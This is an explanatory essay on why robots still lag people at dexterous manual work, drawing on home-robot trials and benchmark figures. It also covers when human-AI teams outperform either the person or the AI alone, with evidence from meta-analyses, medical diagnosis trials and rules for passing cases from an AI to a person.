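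Touch helps most when the view is blocked. With a clear view, it reduces the error only from 2 mm to 1.7 mm. But when the fingers cover the hole, the error by sight alone might rise to 10 mm, and adding touch would reduce it to 2.9 mm. This is why a robot can fold towels well but still be unable to fasten a button.

The rule assumes that the two senses make independent errors and that neither is consistently wrong in one direction. Engineers use the same rule to merge sensor readings, so the rule itself gives people no advantage, but a robot without touch has no touch readings to combine with its camera images.

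### Lumps and smells

People have a good sense of touch, but they aren't reliable at every task that uses it. Mary Barton and colleagues pooled studies of breast cancer screening in 1999 and estimated that examination by hand found about 54% of cancers and correctly cleared about 94% of women without cancer. Hospitals also screen with X-rays, which show tumours too small for anyone to feel. When the purpose of a manual task is to obtain information, a machine can often get it some other way, so the task may be automated even if robot hands are weak. A scan can't replace a task like turning a patient in bed, where the nurse has to move the patient.

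Machines have come closer to people at smell than one might expect. Brian Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how a molecule smells from its structure, then tested it on 400 molecules that weren't in its training data. For 53% of them, the model's description was closer to the average of a trained panel than the typical panel member's was. But the model works from the structure of a known molecule and doesn't sample the air. A cook who notices that a pan is starting to burn, by contrast, is smelling an unknown mixture that changes by the second.

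Taste raises another problem because whether a soup is good depends on whether people like it. Instruments can measure its salt and acid, but someone still has to say which flavors they prefer, much as the owner of the software firm has to decide how much a delay matters.

### From images to movement

Most leading robots now run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Helix* describes how Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, splits this work between two parts. The slower part, built on a model that handles images and text, interprets the scene and the instruction and sends a compressed summary of what to do to the faster part. The faster part combines that summary with the latest images to produce movements 200 times a second. The next version adds a third part, trained in simulation, that keeps the whole body balanced.

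A robot that issues 200 commands a second sends 14 in the 70 milliseconds a person needs to tighten a slipping grip. The delay between sensing and moving is usually longer than the gap between commands, but the rate of control probably isn't what limits robots. Without a slip sensor, the robot can't respond to a slip until it is visible.

Developers train these models partly on demonstrations. A person operates the robot remotely, or moves a matching copy of it by hand, and repeats a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times. The model learns to reproduce the movements. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says the operator feels few of the forces on the robot and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Holson estimated from videos that this method gave a precision of 1 to 3 cm. That is good enough for a towel, but a shirt button is only about 1 cm across.

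Developers pretrain a model on a wide range of data so that each new task takes less effort. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained on one task each, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

Pretraining needs far more data than operators can supply, so companies record people doing ordinary work. Video is cheap to collect, but it doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing. The company Sunday, which makes a wheeled home robot called Memo, uses gloves shaped like the robot's hands. Euronews (2025) reports that more than 500 people were wearing the gloves in late 2025, and that the gloves recorded, among other things, the force used to lift objects.

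### Brooks's case against learning from video

In September 2025, Brooks argued that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by learning from video. He has built robots for about half a century, but his current company sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in humanoids failing.

Successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models inspired the attempt to teach robots physical skills from video. Brooks argues that engineers first had to build a stage that put the data for those systems into a usable form, although developers often say the systems learned everything from raw data. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands. These techniques grew out of work by telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. People have never had a reason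 to record touch, send it over a distance and play it back, so nobody knows which parts of the touch signal matter. Video doesn't record that signal at all, so collecting more video won't supply it.

He also doubted that developers were teaching the right thing. Current methods learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this estimate with that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that this was "a few-years-away problem".

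One reader replied that sceptics had similarly argued that a system with only words, and no access to the things they refer to, could never become fluent, yet language models did. This is a fair warning, but the comparison is incomplete because a text contains everything a language model has to produce, while a video of a hand doesn't contain the forces a robot has to apply. Forces do leave visible traces, such as a dented sponge or a stretched sleeve, so Brooks's argument holds for a given task only if those traces are too faint, or too well hidden by the hand, for a model to learn from.

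### Demonstrations since then

Holson proposed 15 everyday tasks that would be hard for robots, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and peeling an orange. He expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. One was making a peanut butter sandwich, which requires spreading with delicate force. For most tasks, the company collected under nine hours of data and used it to adapt its existing model.

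The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A model without the company's pretraining on robot data succeeded at none of the tasks. These results count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, since the robots learned several acts that seem to require touch. The results don't show human-level dexterity, because the robots failed nearly half the time and the company trained them on each task. Rivière and Denain found no evidence that the robots' skill with the key transferred to other locks.

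Holson has since published harder tests. In one, from *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a robot and a person carry a coffee table through a door, with the robot walking backwards. People who carry furniture together can feel through it what the other is about to do, so the table tests Brooks's argument better than a towel, which a robot can fold by sight.

The companies have also moved towards Brooks's view that robots need touch data. He mainly criticized Tesla and Figure, which were then relying on video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* had reported that its robots learned to find their way through cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone, though walking around a room needs little touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* then announced cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, and the model uses both. If such robots become dexterous in the next few years, Brooks will have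 been right about the data they need but wrong about how long it would take.

### Strange homes, factories and laboratories

By July 2026, a robot could fold laundry reliably in homes it had never entered. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that its robot, Memo, folded a garment without help in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). The garments came crumpled from piles and baskets. The company excluded socks and underwear, which people mostly pair or sort. Sunday tested its own product, but it fixed the grading rules beforehand, had two annotators check each attempt and published the videos.

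Sunday also measured how much pretraining contributed. Without it, a model trained on a small amount of data from the company's own rooms succeeded in 96% of attempts there and 14% in unfamiliar settings. With the full pretraining data, both rates were 100%, each based on 50 attempts. The drop from 96% to 14% is another case of distribution shift, which broad pretraining nearly removed for this one task. This is the best evidence so far for the view that Moravec's paradox comes from missing data. It is weaker evidence about touch, because folding is among the tasks that Holson thought a robot could do by sight.

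In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes on three tasks: tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a success rate of 56%, against 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. Figure ran 420 trials (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). The robots had learned the tasks elsewhere but had no data from these homes. A trial failed if any part of the task was incomplete or if a person stepped in for safety (腾讯科技, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*).

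The robots were slow in both tests. Memo took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that four towels took more than five minutes in Figure's video. Rivière and Denain had found in February that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people.

Robots perform best in surroundings arranged for them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows varied goods, works behind a barrier at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. In 2025, a Figure humanoid working behind added safety barriers at a BMW plant moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds.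 These numbers don't show whether the humanoid was cheaper than a worker.

| Work and date of report | Success rate | Speed | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding garments, July 2026 (Sunday) | 99.1% | 2 min 13 s each | Unfamiliar homes |
| Tidying, beds and towels, September 2026 (Salvador) | 56% | Over 5 min for four towels | Unfamiliar homes |
| Holson's tasks, December 2025 (Physical Intelligence) | 52% | About 5 times slower than a person with a key | Trained for each task |
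| Sorting packages, February 2026 (Rivière and Denain) | About 95% | About 4 times slower than a worker | Prepared conveyor belt |
| Picking warehouse goods, February 2026 (Rivière and Denain) | Over 99% | Close to human | Built around the robot |

Laboratories can be arranged in the same way. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool had a mobile robot run 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. It positioned itself at each bench using a laser scanner and touch, without a camera. The robot made a limited set of movements between instruments in known positions, so the result shows how far automation can go without general dexterity. A robot like this wouldn't necessarily be able to replace a technician in an ordinary laboratory.

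### Who is operating the robot

A robot's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work a person did. Sunday counted only autonomous attempts, and Figure counted a safety intervention as a failure. Products on sale, however, can include human help. Salvador reports that 1X sells its NEO home robot with basic autonomy and lets owners book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but Rivière and Denain note that many unusual cases needed a remote operator.

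NEO with an operator on call is human-AI teaming, much like Waymo's arrangement for its driverless cars. It can be a sensible way to start, because the operator handles the hard cases while producing training data. It also lets a stranger see inside the home. A buyer comparing NEO with a cleaner would need to know what share of the work the operator does, since that share is still human labour.

Home services are nevertheless starting. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported in October on a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoid robots. Sunday states that its autumn trial with families covered only laundry. Folding laundry well would not be enough to keep a job as a cleaner.

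### Twenty steps in a row

Most jobs take several steps, and each added step lowers the chance of finishing the whole job. If a robot succeeds at 95% of steps and one failure ruins the job, it finishes a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 95% of such jobs, it would need to succeed at about 99.7% of steps.

The calculation helps in comparing the two home tests. Sunday scored one garment at a time, while Figure's tidying task required the robot to put away 13 to 15 toys. If Memo had to fold 14 garments without a single failure, its 99.1% success rate would fall to 88%. Similarly, a 56% success rate over 14 toys would mean about 96% per toy. This comparison is rough because Figure's 56% is an average over three tasks. A gap remains between the two robots, but much of the apparent difference comes from the length of the task each company chose to score.

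The calculation is pessimistic for two reasons. It assumes that failures are independent, which they rarely are, since a robot that can handle one corner of a bed can usually handle the next. More importantly, it assumes that failures can't be corrected, when many can. If a robot detects every failure and gets one more try with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job 95% of the time. If it detects only half its failures, the job succeeds about 59% of the time. Touch helps people greatly in detecting failures, because they feel at once that a button has not gone through.

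Mistakes in some physical tasks can't be undone. A robot that drops a T-shirt can pick it up again, but it can't restore a broken glass or an overcooked steak. This is partly why Rivière and Denain rated cooking as one of the least developed household skills for robots. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted a complete recipe, such as a pasta dish, apart from specialised kitchen machines.

### Where the 12% comes from

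The most widely quoted success rate for household robots is much lower than either company's result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks. Its *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples. Margondai and colleagues repeat the 12% figure in their list of lasting human advantages.

eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* connects the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities on which the top team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. BEHAVIOR-1K runs in a simulator, where a program controls a virtual robot in a virtual home. The chores are realistic in that people do them every day, but no physical robot folded or washed anything. The figure therefore can't show how often real robots fail in real homes, and in particular it doesn't contradict Sunday's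 99.1%.

Margondai and colleagues compare the 12% with a human score that they set at 100% because people do such chores routinely. That score is not a measurement either, though people would presumably do very well at the real chores.

eWeek contrasts the 12.4% with 89.4% on RLBench, an older benchmark, as a gap between the laboratory and the living room. RLBench is also a simulation, with much shorter tasks, so the length of the tasks probably explains a good deal of the difference. Over 20 independent steps, a success rate of 12.4% would correspond to about 90% per step. The 12% is useful as a dated measure of how well models plan and carry out long chores in simulation, before the large improvements of 2026.

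### Separating the model from the body

A firm can find out whether a robot's hardware or its model is holding it back by having a skilled person operate it remotely. If the person can do the job through the robot's cameras and hands, the model is the weak part. If the person fails too, a better model may not help much. Figure's comparison also isolates the model, since it kept the hardware the same and pretraining raised the result from 9% to 56%.

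General AI models already do much of the planning for robots. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's Astra to a small humanoid with ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot cleared up coffee bags, threw out cartons that had gone bad and fetched medicine that was initially out of sight. These are demonstrations without a success rate, but they suggest that a robot no longer needs special training to work out what a request means, and that the remaining difficulty is more in its skills and hands.

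Some failures come from the robot's hardware rather than its model. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules of the test. Brooks points out that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, and that no hand with jointed fingers has been strong and durable enough for industrial use.

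Robots with legs pose a danger to people nearby that wheeled robots mostly avoid. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and current humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to make sudden corrections. Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-sized humanoid when it is walking. A robot that needs this much distance can't help a frail person out of bed, however capable its AI model is.

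Batteries and speed limit how much work a robot can do in a day. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, and wheeled ones for 10 to 20. Rivière and Denain argue that long hours can make up for some slowness. A robot that works 20 hours a day can match a person's eight-hour shift if it is at most 2.5 times slower. If it also works weekends, it can be up to 3.5 times slower and still match someone who works a 40-hour week. Many of the robots they reviewed were slower than that.

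In a home, the owner's time matters more than the robot's. At its mean time of 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, Memo would take about 46 minutes to fold 20 garments, but the owner could spend those minutes on something else. Although Memo is far slower than its owner, it has the comparative advantage in folding because there is no more valuable task it could do instead.

Whether the robot is worth having then depends on its price. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, while Figure's latest humanoid costs about $130,000 by Rivière and Denain's estimate. For a household that pays a cleaner $25 an hour, the monthly subscription costs about the same as 20 hours of cleaning. A robot that takes five times as long as the cleaner would need 100 hours a month to do the same work, or a little over three hours a day, which its owner might not mind. But if the owner has to spend even ten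 minutes of each hour watching it and fixing its mistakes, that adds up to nearly 17 hours a month, compared with the 20 hours the cleaner would need to do the whole job.

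## When a human-AI team beats either one alone

An owner who spends ten minutes of every hour correcting a household robot is working in a team with it. People usually compare such a team with the person working alone. To choose between automation and teaming, they also need to compare the team with the AI working alone.

Researchers call it augmentation when a human-AI team does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which many of them call synergy, is a higher standard that requires the team to do better than either the person or the AI alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve augmentation just by always taking its advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, unless the law or ethics requires it.

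A human-AI team can beat either one alone only if the person and the AI make different mistakes, since otherwise neither can correct the other. The team also needs some way to tell who is right when they disagree.

### Rescued cases and spoiled cases

Suppose an AI reads scans correctly in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases, only the AI in 18%, only the doctor in 8%, and neither in 2%. The complementarity region is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right, which here is 8%. A team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would score 98%.

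Real teams choose less well. Let *a* be the share of the 8% in which the team picks the doctor's correct answer, and *b* the share of the 18% in which it picks the AI's correct answer. The team then scores 72 + 8*a* + 18*b*, so it beats the AI only if 8*a* + 18*b* is more than 18. If *a* is one half, *b* must be more than 14 ÷ 18, or about 78%. Even if the team always picked the doctor's correct answer, *b* would have to be more than about 56%.

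We can also write this condition as 8*a* > 18(1 − *b*). The left side counts the cases where the doctor corrects the AI's mistake, and the right side counts those where the doctor overrules a correct AI and introduces an error. The doctor has more than twice as many chances to introduce an error as to correct one.

Now suppose the doctor cannot tell who is right and accepts the AI's answer in a fixed share *p* of disagreements. Then *b* is *p* and *a* is 1 − *p*, and the team scores 80 + 10*p* percent. If the doctor tosses a coin, the team scores 85%, 5 points better than the doctor alone and 5 points worse than the AI. A hospital that compared the team only with its doctors would count this as a success. The team cannot score above 90% at any value of *p*, so complementarity requires the doctor to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

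This arithmetic assumes that two wrong answers never lead to a right one, but discussion can sometimes produce one. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. By combining what each knows, they might reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. In a made-up set of 25 cases, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, including 5 that both get wrong, so the person could correct 8 of the AI's errors. The team corrects 3 of these 8, solves 3 of the 5 that neither could solve alone, and gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. It ends with 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone.

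Hemmer and colleagues trace useful disagreement to two sources, different information and different abilities. They tested the first with house prices, where people saw a photograph of the property and the AI had only a table of data. They tested the second with image classification. In both experiments, teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

### When both make the same mistakes

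Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a blurred scan is hard for both the doctor and the AI. If they keep their accuracies of 80% and 90% but make more of their mistakes on the same cases, the complementarity region shrinks.

| Both wrong | Only the doctor right | Score with perfect choice | *b* needed if *a* is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 8% | 98% | Over 78% |
| 6% | 4% | 94% | Over 86% |
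| 10% | 0% | 90% | Impossible |

People's errors overlap too. If three people are each right 67.8% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 75.6% of the time. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer-diagnosis experiment, people working without AI averaged 67.8%, but combining their answers by majority vote raised accuracy to only 70.5%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much the judgments of people and machines overlap and worked out how much this reduces the benefit of combining them. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. In their model, each judge, human or machine, has a hidden score for every category, and the right category tends to score higher than the others. The ratio of this lead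 to the random variation in the scores is the judge's strength, and stronger judges are more accurate. A correlation, ρ, describes how closely two judges' scores for the same picture rise and fall together.

When two judges are equally strong, combining their scores in the best way multiplies their strength by √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between them. That is 1.41 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, and about 0.7 between two people or two machines. On this model, pairing a person with an equally strong machine multiplies strength by 1.20, while pairing two people or two machines multiplies it by only 1.08.

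The advantage disappears quickly if one judge is weaker. Set the machine's strength to 1 and the person's to *h*. The formula for a mixed pair then gives the square of the team's strength as 1 + (*h* − ρ)² ÷ (1 − ρ²). With ρ at 0.4 and *h* at 0.7, the team's strength is 1.05, less than the 1.08 from adding a second machine. At the same ρ, a person with 40% of the machine's strength adds nothing, and the person becomes a better partner than a second machine only at about 79%.

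This fits the experiment, in which mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. Beating both kinds of pair is a stricter test than beating the better partner working alone, but it is the relevant test for a firm that can cheaply run a second model.

In this experiment, a formula chose between the answers based on each judge's confidence and which categories each tended to confuse. With that information, the mixed pairs correctly classified 93.3% of the least distorted pictures and 74.8% of the most distorted, compared with 89.5% and 63.6% without it. Confidence is therefore one practical way to tell who is right, and researchers tested it again in 2026 as a rule for passing cases to people.

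The programs were image classifiers from the 2010s, so the correlation of 0.4 may not hold for current models. Language models learn from what people have written, which could make their mistakes more like ours. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI may offer scientists little independent information because both rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

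### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To compare results in different units, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation is roughly how far individual scores typically lie from the average. If it is 10 points on a test, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

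On average, human-AI teams beat people working alone by a *g* of 0.64, but did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score 6.4 points more than the person and 2.3 points less than the better of the two. So the average team had augmentation (it beat the person alone) without complementarity (it did not beat both the person and the AI).

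The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
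| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The participants could have scored 69% on the hotel reviews by following the AI in a random 78% of cases (55 + 0.78 × 18), so their score is no evidence that they knew when to trust it. With the birds, random switching could not have taken them above 81%, so they must have had some idea of who was right. If the errors were independent, picking the correct answer whenever either the human or the AI had it would have given about 95%, and the team achieved most of that gain over 81%.

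Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. That is plausible, but there may be a simpler explanation. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they covered. If people tend to keep their own answers, they lose little when they are better than the AI, but a good deal when the AI is better. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

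### Deciding and creating

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the team did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, *g* was +0.19. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives diagnosing patients, forecasting demand and spotting deepfakes as examples of decision tasks, and summarising social media posts and making images as creation tasks.

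Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. The difference between creation and decision tasks is less likely to be due to chance. It probably comes from how the work is divided. To illustrate a story, a person can choose the scene while the AI fills in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so one answer had to be discarded when they differed.

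If this is right, splitting a decision into parts should help too. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero. Many more experiments showed people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither significantly changed the team's performance.

### How far the averages apply

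Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in how teams compared with the better of the human or AI alone came from something other than sampling error. A firm therefore can't use the average of −0.23 to predict how its own team will do. The experiments also covered only tasks that people and AI can each do alone, so they leave out work that requires both.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that most neglected features that help people learn to use the AI, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. A doctor who never learns which scans the AI misread has little basis for deciding when to overrule it. Teams that received feedback on their decisions did somewhat better relative to whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone, though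 the researchers call this finding tentative.

One of the paper's referees objected that average accuracy is the wrong measure for high-stakes work. The referee argued that people stay involved in radiology and bail decisions because of rare, serious errors, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system (*Nature Human Behaviour*, *Peer Review Information* file).

To include this in the arithmetic, suppose each AI mistake in the doctor's 8% does five times as much harm as a spoiled case. If the doctor rescues half of them, the benefit is 8 × ½ × 5 = 20, which is more than the 18 the team would lose if the doctor overruled the AI every time it alone was right. A team can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than the AI. But this works only if people catch the serious errors. If those errors occur in cases that confuse both the doctor and the AI, adding the doctor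 raises costs without improving safety.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older than today's language models. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for new experiments on a schedule, read them and extract the numbers. The first published run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

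Teams again beat people alone, by a *g* of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the human or AI alone, by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments, so the change isn't evidence that teams are getting worse.

That comparison also rests on 171 of the 1,955 results, under 9%, because most experimenters still don't measure the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed experiments, and publication takes time, so few of the models tested are likely to be as capable as those of late 2026.

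Teams did better relative to the stronger of the person or the AI working alone when the two divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This fits the earlier guess about why teams do better at creating than at deciding. The researchers treat it as a lead to follow up, because experiments with divided work may also differ from the other experiments in other ways.

### Doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 without doctors

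The best-known medical example is a trial from late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

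The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points above the median for doctors who used it.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors received no training in using it and many had rarely or never used it. GPT-4's score comes from three runs through only six cases, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Clinicians had already collected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The trial therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors in a clinic.

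It also doesn't show why they gained so little. The doctors may have asked poor questions, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that nobody tested these explanations. The result doesn't hold for every medical task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher on open-ended questions about managing a patient's care.

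A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), changed how doctors and the AI worked together. In it, 70 doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to assess the case itself, compare its view with the doctor's, and set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, against 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's summary and 87% according to its results section, and neither group of doctors differed significantly from it. Better collaboration therefore achieved most of the gain that was missing in the first trial, but the doctors still didn't improve on the AI.

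Whether the doctor or the AI went first may have affected how independent their opinions were. When doctors went first, they pasted their answers in along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers but, judging by the transcripts, it apparently didn't always do so. An AI influenced by the doctor's diagnosis is less able to correct it.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a trial of another diagnostic system. Doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in 35 to 47% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestions. The AI was presumably wrong in some of these cases too, so *b*, how often a correct AI prevails, would be higher than that, but it would have to be much higher to reach the 78% in the example of the scans. Some doctors also gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong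 suggestion.

### Pooling diagnoses without discussion

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, got a better result by combining doctors' and models' diagnoses with a formula instead of letting either make the final choice. They took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors had already entered over 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses, and asked five language models for their own lists. The formula gave a diagnosis 1 point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and gave more weight to sources that had been accurate on other cases.

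Suppose a doctor and two models each put a different wrong diagnosis first and the correct one, pneumonia, second. With equal weights, each wrong diagnosis gets 1 point and pneumonia gets 3 × ½ = 1.5, so the pooled list puts pneumonia first even though none of the three did. This works because there are thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers tend to be spread among them while the correct one collects points from several lists.

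Adding one doctor improved the result for every model, although most models were more accurate than the average doctor. Mixed groups of doctors and models beat groups of only doctors or only models. The models also agreed with each other more than with the doctors, especially when they were wrong, much as Steyvers and colleagues had found with pictures.

We can calculate the complementarity region from the published figures. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual doctor named it in about 30% of those, so the region was about 10% of all cases. Both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of all cases. Doctors missed 49% of diagnoses overall, so if the errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 17%. The mistakes therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

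The two studies are compatible because they combined doctors and models differently. In the first trial, doctors saw GPT-4's answer and decided what to do with it. In the pooling study, no doctor saw a model's answer, so the opinions stayed independent, and a formula settled the disagreements. The results are evidence that doctors' judgements contained something the models lacked, and that giving doctors a chatbot may not be the best way to use what they add.

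The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors favoured instructive cases, so the set may lack many of the simple ones where a second opinion changes nothing. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. Doctors could stop at one diagnosis, while the models always gave five, so the doctors' lists may leave out diagnoses they would have considered.

### Cases that every AI missed

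With newer models, doctors may have less to add. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) compared eight doctors with five AI systems on 150 invented consultations in Polish. Each doctor or system questioned a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. The doctors gave the right main diagnosis in 57% of cases. The AI systems scored between 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82% for Doctorina, a medical product whose makers ran the study.

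Doctorina missed 27 cases, and at least one of the other four systems got 19 of these right. All five systems missed the remaining eight, and in seven of those every doctor who had seen the case missed it too. Someone who always picked the right answer when any of the five systems gave it would therefore have solved 142 of the 150 cases, or 143 if they could also pick from the doctors' answers.

Nobody has a perfect way to choose between the systems, so a doctor might still help by recognising which one is right. Each case had only one or two doctors, and more doctors might have solved some of the eight. But if these figures are typical, a hospital using one AI system would solve more cases by adding other systems than by adding a doctor, at least when everyone works from the same written conversation.

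That condition matters because it removes one of the two sources of useful disagreement. The patients were invented, so the doctors couldn't notice a smell or a limp or draw on earlier visits, and they knew nothing that the AI couldn't also find out by asking. Doctors who see real patients often do know more than the AI, as did the people who could see photographs of the houses. A hospital deciding whether to keep doctors in the team should therefore run its comparison on real patients and let the doctors use everything they normally see and hear. It should also test a second AI system in the doctors' place.

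## Deciding which cases go to a person

Even if its doctors can improve on its AI's results, a hospital can let the AI decide most scans alone and pass the rest to a doctor. Passing cases from an AI to a person according to a rule is called deferral. It saves doctors time and prevents them from overruling the AI when it is right on the cases it keeps. But it also prevents them from correcting the AI's mistakes on those cases, so the result depends on which cases the rule sends to a doctor.

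### Passing on the least certain cases

Between the 1950s and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed penalty, *c*, to declining. The program should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below *c*. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2, so the program answers whenever it is more than 80% confident, whether its confidence is 88% or 96%.

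Chow's rule is easy to use because it needs only the program's confidence. However, it assumes that people find every case equally hard. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting unpigmented melanomas and so passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse, the patient would be better off with the uncertain model.

A better rule compares the two. A case should go to a person only when

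Sending a case to a person is worthwhile when the expected cost of the person's errors, plus the cost of their time, is less than the expected cost of the AI's errors. In each case, the expected cost is the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of an error.

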